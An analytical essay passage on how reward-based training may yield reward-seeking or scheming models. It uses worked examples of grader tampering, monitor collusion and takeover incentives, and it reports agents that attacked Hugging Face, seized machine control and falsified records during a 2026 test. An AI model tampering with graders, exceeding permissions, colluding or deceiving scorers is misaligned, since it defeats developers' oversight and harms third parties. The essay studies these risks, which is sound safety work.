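Byrnes is more pessimistic about reward-based training in general. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he argues that almost every reward function in the literature will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do something terrible. His argument is mainly about future brain-like systems, but he thinks it also covers language models if they get most of their ability from reinforcement learning.

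One reply is that any reward covers a limited stretch of behaviour, so training favours power-seeking only if it increases reward within that stretch. MONA makes the stretch as short as possible. Byrnes doubts that this would limit a brain-like system's goals, because people can pursue goals that take decades to reach. A ten-year-old, for example, may be working towards a career that is more than ten years away.

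The example shows that a mind can have long-term aims without long-term rewards, though it doesn't show that MONA would tend to produce them. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that if developers give a model a character of its own, it may pursue multi-step exploits that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

Useful work may also be hard to divide into short steps. A project that depends on a year of accumulated memory might make little sense to an overseer who sees only one hour of the work. Developers would then be tempted to reward the finished project, and that later reward would again reinforce everything that led to it.

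### From real scores to hypothetical approval

Arthur aims at a rating that Hugh may never give, whereas MONA trains a model on ratings that an overseer actually gives. After training, the model has to act without those ratings, and the experiments don't establish what it would then aim at.

The programming model might write varied tests because it aims at whatever the rater would approve of, as Arthur does with Hugh. It might instead want a high score for its current action, much like the classic reward-seeker in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which wants high reward on the current episode. It might also care about good tests for their own sake, or have learned a habit with no general aim.

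All four models could earn the same scores in training. They might behave differently if one action let them write a perfect score into the training record. The model that wants a high score would have a reason to take that action, while a model that aims at the rater's hypothetical approval would refuse if it expected the rater to condemn it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't run a test that would distinguish these possibilities.

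## Language models that aim at what a grader would reward

Developers score a language model many times during training, then release it to users who mostly don't score it. If training left the model aiming for high scores, it might keep aiming for the score it would get if somebody graded it, which would make it a lot like Arthur.

Models can learn to do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and a program that seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Similarly, a reward-seeker aims for a high score from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers.

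Much of this discussion uses terms from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), some of which he took from Ajeya Cotra. A model plays the training game if it understands its training process and aims for reward on the current episode. Carlsmith calls it a reward-on-the-episode seeker if it values reward for its own sake, and a schemer if it seeks reward to help itself or other AIs gain power later.

Training by reward makes highly rewarded actions more likely, whatever aims lead to them, so it doesn't have to produce either kind of model. Ngo expects reward to be a hard goal to learn, because it isn't in the text and images a model works from. Similarly, people care about their children more readily than about their genes. Christiano answers that human ratings don't perfectly track whether a task was done well, so a model that cares only about the task will score lower than one that cares about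 the ratings. He thought training had about an even chance of producing a model that cares about the ratings.

### If this episode were sampled

When nobody grades an episode, "the reward for this episode" has no obvious meaning. Christiano takes it to mean the reward the model would get if developers picked the episode for training. This is clear for an ordinary episode because developers already train on random samples of what their released models do, so the only change to imagine is that the random draw picked this episode.

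The meaning of "reward" is less clear in strange cases. Another participant in the discussion imagined an AI that copies itself to an outside server just before an explosion destroys the lab and the machinery that records rewards. Christiano agreed that "reward" could mean several things there, but he didn't think this mattered for ordinary episodes.

A model that aims at reward could aim at different versions of it. Carlsmith distinguishes the reward a model will actually get from the reward it would get if developers evaluated the episode. He also distinguishes a fixed grading process from one that can change. In 2024, a model trained in 2023 might still aim at what the 2023 process would reward, or it might aim at what the current process rewards. A model might also aim at the output of a physical process, or at what some imagined evaluators would think. Carlsmith calls the second a "platonic"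 reward process.

A model that aims at what the 2023 grading process would reward gains nothing by altering the 2024 grader, just as an agent that judges plans by its present scoring program gains nothing by rewriting that program. But Carlsmith thinks this aim is less likely to last, because developers who keep training the model with a new grader will train away behaviour that suits only the old one. He is less sure what a model that cares about imagined evaluators would do, but he still worries that it would have the usual reasons to seek power.

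### How a small chance of grading makes the reward real

A model's expected reward splits in the same way as the counterfactual oracle's. If $T$ is the event that developers sample the episode for training and $R$ is the reward the grader gives, the reward the model can expect to receive from an act $a$ is

$$P(T\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid T,a].$$

On Christiano's reading, the model maximises only $\mathbb{E}[R\mid T,a]$, the expected reward if it is sampled. A model that cares about actual reward maximises this quantity multiplied by the probability of being sampled.

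Suppose developers grade one episode in 1,000, regardless of what the model does. Honest work would earn 0.8 if graded, and altering the grader would earn 1. The expected rewards are 0.0008 and 0.001, so a model that aims only at actual reward prefers to alter the grader, just as it would if every episode were graded. A model that considers only the case in which its episode is graded compares 0.8 with 1 and makes the same choice.

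Arthur's designer can use Hugh's views from before Arthur acts, so Arthur can't change them. But the reward in $\mathbb{E}[R\mid T,a]$ comes from a real grader that runs after the model has acted. If the model alters the grader, the score changes in the one case in 1,000 where developers sample the episode. The model therefore has a reason to control the grading process, even though it may never receive that score.

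The low chance of grading can restrain a model that also values other things. Suppose altering the grader means breaking a promise to the user, and the model values keeping the promise at 0.01. If it weighs reward by the chance of receiving it, altering the grader would gain it 0.0002 in expectation and lose it 0.01, so it keeps the promise. But if it acts as though developers will certainly sample the episode, the gain becomes 0.2, so it alters the grader.

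Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes a model of the second kind as conditioning on being in training. However strong the evidence that training is over, the model imagines the most likely way it could still be in training and acts as if that were true. He sees some reason for training to favour such models, because a model that doesn't condition might make less effort when it wrongly thinks nobody is grading it. The effect could be weak, though, if models in training are never as confident that they have been released as models that really have been.

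A model that cares about actual reward might also try to make grading more likely. Ngo thought a model that wanted reward would spend its time persuading people to add its episode to the training data, and that they would surely notice. He also imagined developers telling a model that they will use its episode only if it misbehaves badly. Suppose good behaviour would earn 0.8 but has a 1% chance of being sampled, while bad behaviour would earn 0.2 and is certain to be sampled. The expected reward is 0.008 for good behaviour and 0.2 for bad behaviour, so a model that wants actual reward misbehaves. A model that considers only what it would earn if sampled compares 0.8 with 0.2 and behaves well.

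Christiano expects training to favour the model that behaves well, because a model that misbehaves to get its episode sampled for grading gets a low reward, and training then makes the misbehaviour less likely. This removes the reason to seek grading but not the reason to tamper with the grader, since successful tampering gets a high reward.

### Reward, return and influence

Training might also produce models that want something close to reward. Mallen calls the wider family fitness-seekers. They want to be the kind of model that training reinforces and developers use, or they want something that leads almost directly to this, such as reward. Mallen describes three idealised types and expects real models to have messier mixtures of motives.

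| What the model wants | What it gains by taking control | What a longer episode changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | It can set the reward that all its actions in the episode share | It has more time to take control before the episode ends |
| Return on one action | It can raise the rewards that follow that action | Little, unless its separate actions cooperate |
| Influence in deployment | Nobody can retrain it or stop using it | Little, because it already cares about what happens through deployment |

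A model that seeks reward on the episode would overwrite its reward if it found a bug that let it. If it cared about the number used in training, it would do this even if the logged score stayed low. It doesn't care what happens after the episode, so it may not mind if people catch it later.

Mallen therefore expects developers to notice such models fairly early. One way to detect them is to truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training inside an isolated system. A model that wants reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum. But the model might suspect that developers will interrupt it and train against what it did. If developers repeatedly train against the results of such tests, the model may learn not to believe the offer.

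The return on an action is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Language models often get a single reward at the end of an episode, and then a model that seeks return on each action behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two behave differently when actions receive different rewards, as in MONA. Mallen suggests that developers could use MONA to train a model to care about single actions, then set the approval to zero for real tasks. The model would then choose each action for the same final reward, so it would be just as useful.

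This model might be safer because it could hardly take over the world with one action. It would need several actions that worked together, and after one of them gained control of the rewards, the model would have no selfish reason to reward the others. When choosing each action, it might also leave the risky work to the others. But Mallen takes little comfort from this, because a model that controlled all the rewards could reward the other actions while giving up almost nothing, so caring about them even slightly would be reason enough to do it.

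A model that seeks influence in deployment will give up reward if that helps it stay in use. It would refuse the offer in an honest test because it knows that developers would stop using a model that accepted. It behaves well as long as people can replace it. If it ever became able to disempower people and was confident of succeeding, taking control would secure its place permanently.

These kinds of model would also behave differently if developers asked them to monitor another copy of themselves. A model that seeks reward on its own episode has no reason to protect the copy, so it would probably report bad behaviour that developers could confirm. A model that seeks influence might not report it if it expected developers to respond by withdrawing both copies. Mallen worries that developers who keep training away the reward-seekers they notice will end up with the more patient, influence-seeking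 models.

### How long an episode lasts

If a model wants reward on the episode, the length of the episode limits how far ahead it has reason to plan. Carlsmith gives an example in which no AI system could seize control of its reward process for at least six months. A model whose episode is shorter has no reason to join an attempt to do so. It would even have a reason to report other AI systems that were planning one, if reporting them earned it more reward.

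Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward, so an episode can cover part of a conversation or span several. If developers train a model to do a task and then separately reward it for confessing any cheating, the task and the confession are different episodes, even in the same transcript. But if a single reward covers work spread over many transcripts, all that work is one episode. A model has little time to take control if it gets its reward after building one training exercise, but it might have enough if it regards its whole deployment as one episode.

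Developers can also be wrong about where an episode ends. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes what developers call an episode from the period over which training pushes the model to care about results. If training lasts from January to July, this period can't be longer than six months, because results after July had no effect on the model.

He illustrates the difference with an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If an episode is really a day long, training should teach it to take the point. Krueger and colleagues tried this with simple agents in 2020. Agents trained by a standard method took the point, as expected. But a method called Q-learning, which was supposed to ignore reward on later days, sometimes taught agents to give the 10 points away. In one set of five runs, two agents did so almost 90% of the time.

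Byrnes doubts that short-term rewards keep a model's aims short-term, and that doubt applies here too. A model rewarded for coins collected within ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. If it behaves the same during those ten minutes as a model that only wants coins within them, the reward does nothing to correct the longer-term aim.

### Caring about other copies

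A model might likewise come to want reward for every copy of itself. Training texts often refer to an AI system by a single name, and developers try to give all copies the same character, so a model could conclude that "my reward" includes the rewards of other copies in other episodes. Copies with this aim would have a reason to cooperate in taking control even if none could do it within its own episode.

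There is a little evidence that a model can try to influence what happens outside its own episode. Researchers deliberately made a model prone to cheating, then asked it to write instructions for a program that detects cheating. The model tried to weaken the detector, although nobody would use the detector on that episode. Because of how the model was made, this is weak evidence about ordinary models.

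Training can discourage such loyalty when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model cheats, and developers then ask it to confess in a separate episode. Keeping quiet might protect a useful trick for other copies, but it lowers the model's reward in that second episode. Under this pressure, the model could lose its wider aim, or it could learn to hide the aim so that training leaves it intact.

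Assuming that a near-future model is one of three kinds of reward-seeker, a researcher estimated in 2026 that there was a 55% chance it would seek reward only on the current episode, a 25% chance it would care about reward beyond the episode and protect this aim from training, and a 20% chance it would care about reward beyond the episode but not protect the aim. These are tentative personal judgments, and they don't cover how likely reward-seeking is in the first place. The researcher considered the narrower aim more likely because near-future models probably won't be good at protecting their aims from training, and because their idea of what counts as themselves seems easy to change.

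### Rewards that arrive later

Developers can accidentally lengthen an episode by correcting past rewards. In a scenario Cotra described, developers reward an action, discover months later that it was harmful, lower the reward and train the model again. Repeated corrections would teach the model to care about the final reward, which might be set long after the action.

Suppose a flattering answer gets a reward of 0.9 today, but there is a 60% chance that an audit will later cut this to 0. Its expected final reward is 0.36. An honest answer gets 0.7 and keeps it. The model would flatter the user if there were no audits, but with audits it answers honestly. Now suppose a third plan gets no reward today but has an 80% chance of giving the model control of the data centre, where it could change its reward to 1. This plan has an expected final reward of 0.8, so the model prefers it to the honest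 answer. Because rewards can be corrected later, the model has a reason to be honest, but also a reason to wait for a chance to edit the record itself.

One participant objected that this last step works only if the model cares about reward itself, because a model that cares about not hurting people wouldn't be tempted by edited numbers. Cotra replied that the model could want something else that depends on surviving training. She argued that in either case the corrections push it to care about a longer future.

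Carlsmith notes that a model might want to make sure nobody ever edits its recorded reward. It would then have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely. He doesn't think such a model counts as seeking reward on the episode, but the two aims are close enough that he advises developers to be careful about changing old rewards.

### Rewards from distant parties

A reward could also come from someone other than the developers. Mallen considers an AI that monitors another AI. The monitored AI might promise to reward the monitor after a takeover if the monitor lets its attack through. The monitor might believe this promise, because an AI that had taken over would have to give up very little to keep it. But the monitor may not care about rewards that come so much later, and developers could make them harder to deliver by not keeping records of the monitor's work.

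Carlsmith describes a stranger possibility, in which a model comes to believe that it is probably in a simulation run by AI systems that have already taken over. These systems would reward or punish the model according to whether it helps an AI takeover. They would do this to influence the few short-sighted models outside any simulation whose help could matter. Carlsmith gives this possibility little weight because it depends on disputed views about how an agent should reason about its place in the world. It also requires the model to suspect these simulators in particular, rather than people or other beings.

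A model that conditions on being graded would give such possibilities more weight than their probabilities warrant. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that developers will grade an episode, and the model thinks there is a separate one-in-1,000 chance that a simulator will. If it considers only the cases where somebody grades it, the simulator accounts for about half of them. If developers graded 10% of episodes instead, the simulator would account for only about 1%. Grading more often would therefore keep the model focused on its developers, as long as it didn't also come to think that a simulator was more likely to grade it.

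Both Mallen and Carlsmith treat these cases as arguments about what some models might do. The evidence from real models concerns more ordinary graders.

### What models write about their graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search it for thoughts about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites 2026 findings by Schoen and Nitishinskaya and by Anthropic that versions of several leading models saved partway through training reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without being prompted to.

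This shows that the models considered the grader, but not why. A schemer would think about the grader too, since it wants to get through training. Mallen also describes a model that sincerely tries to help but has learned to assume that users want whatever earns reward. If someone convinced this model that the user didn't want that, it might behave better, whereas a pure reward-seeker wouldn't have that reason to change.

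Training records show that developers can reinforce the behaviour that worries them. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it exactly, and was rewarded in training. Another agent had to make an online post show a particular time, but the page it was using had no setting for this. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and was also rewarded.

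Neither case required a long plan or a wish to dominate anyone. The agent working on the post needed more control than its developers had given it, and it got a better score by taking that control. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of models from the training runs before the attack and found that cheating became more common as the runs went on. In one of those runs, agents also became more likely to probe systems they weren't supposed to use.

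### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could attack software through known weaknesses. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

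In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks were impossible. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had also found a way to work out the flags without completing the tasks.

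The agents still didn't think they could pass. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would examine the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. An agent that had already seen its flag thought this alone might disqualify it. So the agents looked for a general way to make their work appear legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records of other test runs that would reveal more about the scorer.

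As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check. The agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them worked hard to satisfy or deceive a part of the judge that didn't exist. Because they misunderstood the scorer, they had a reason to act on the world that they would otherwise have lacked.

At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. When the agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. They also seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read their reasoning, where many described these plans openly. OpenAI likewise found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

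Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others learn about the scorer. A model that wanted only reward on its own episode would have no reason to do this while it could still pass. But the organisers often recruited agents that had little working time left, and told some that they had no score to lose because they had already seen their flags. Those agents could help without giving up any reward. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task.

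OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass by some route other than the intended one. METR's account, that they wanted knowledge of the scorer rather than answers, is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already produce their flags kept going. The evidence is limited, though, because Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and couldn't question the main model involved. Their investigation also didn't cover how training had led to the behaviour.

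OpenAI calls the attack an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join in. In a later test based on ExploitGym, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. That result is encouraging for ordinary use, but a persistent agent that can't satisfy a grader honestly may still be under strong pressure to find another way to pass.

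The scorer was real, and the agents expected it to score their work. Their behaviour is good evidence that agents can go to great lengths to learn how a scorer works when their score depends on it. It doesn't show that they were aiming at hypothetical approval, or even that they valued the score for itself. An agent that badly wanted to finish its task, and took a passing score as proof that it had, might have done the same. To tell these aims apart, researchers would have to observe such agents when they are convinced that nobody will ever score them.
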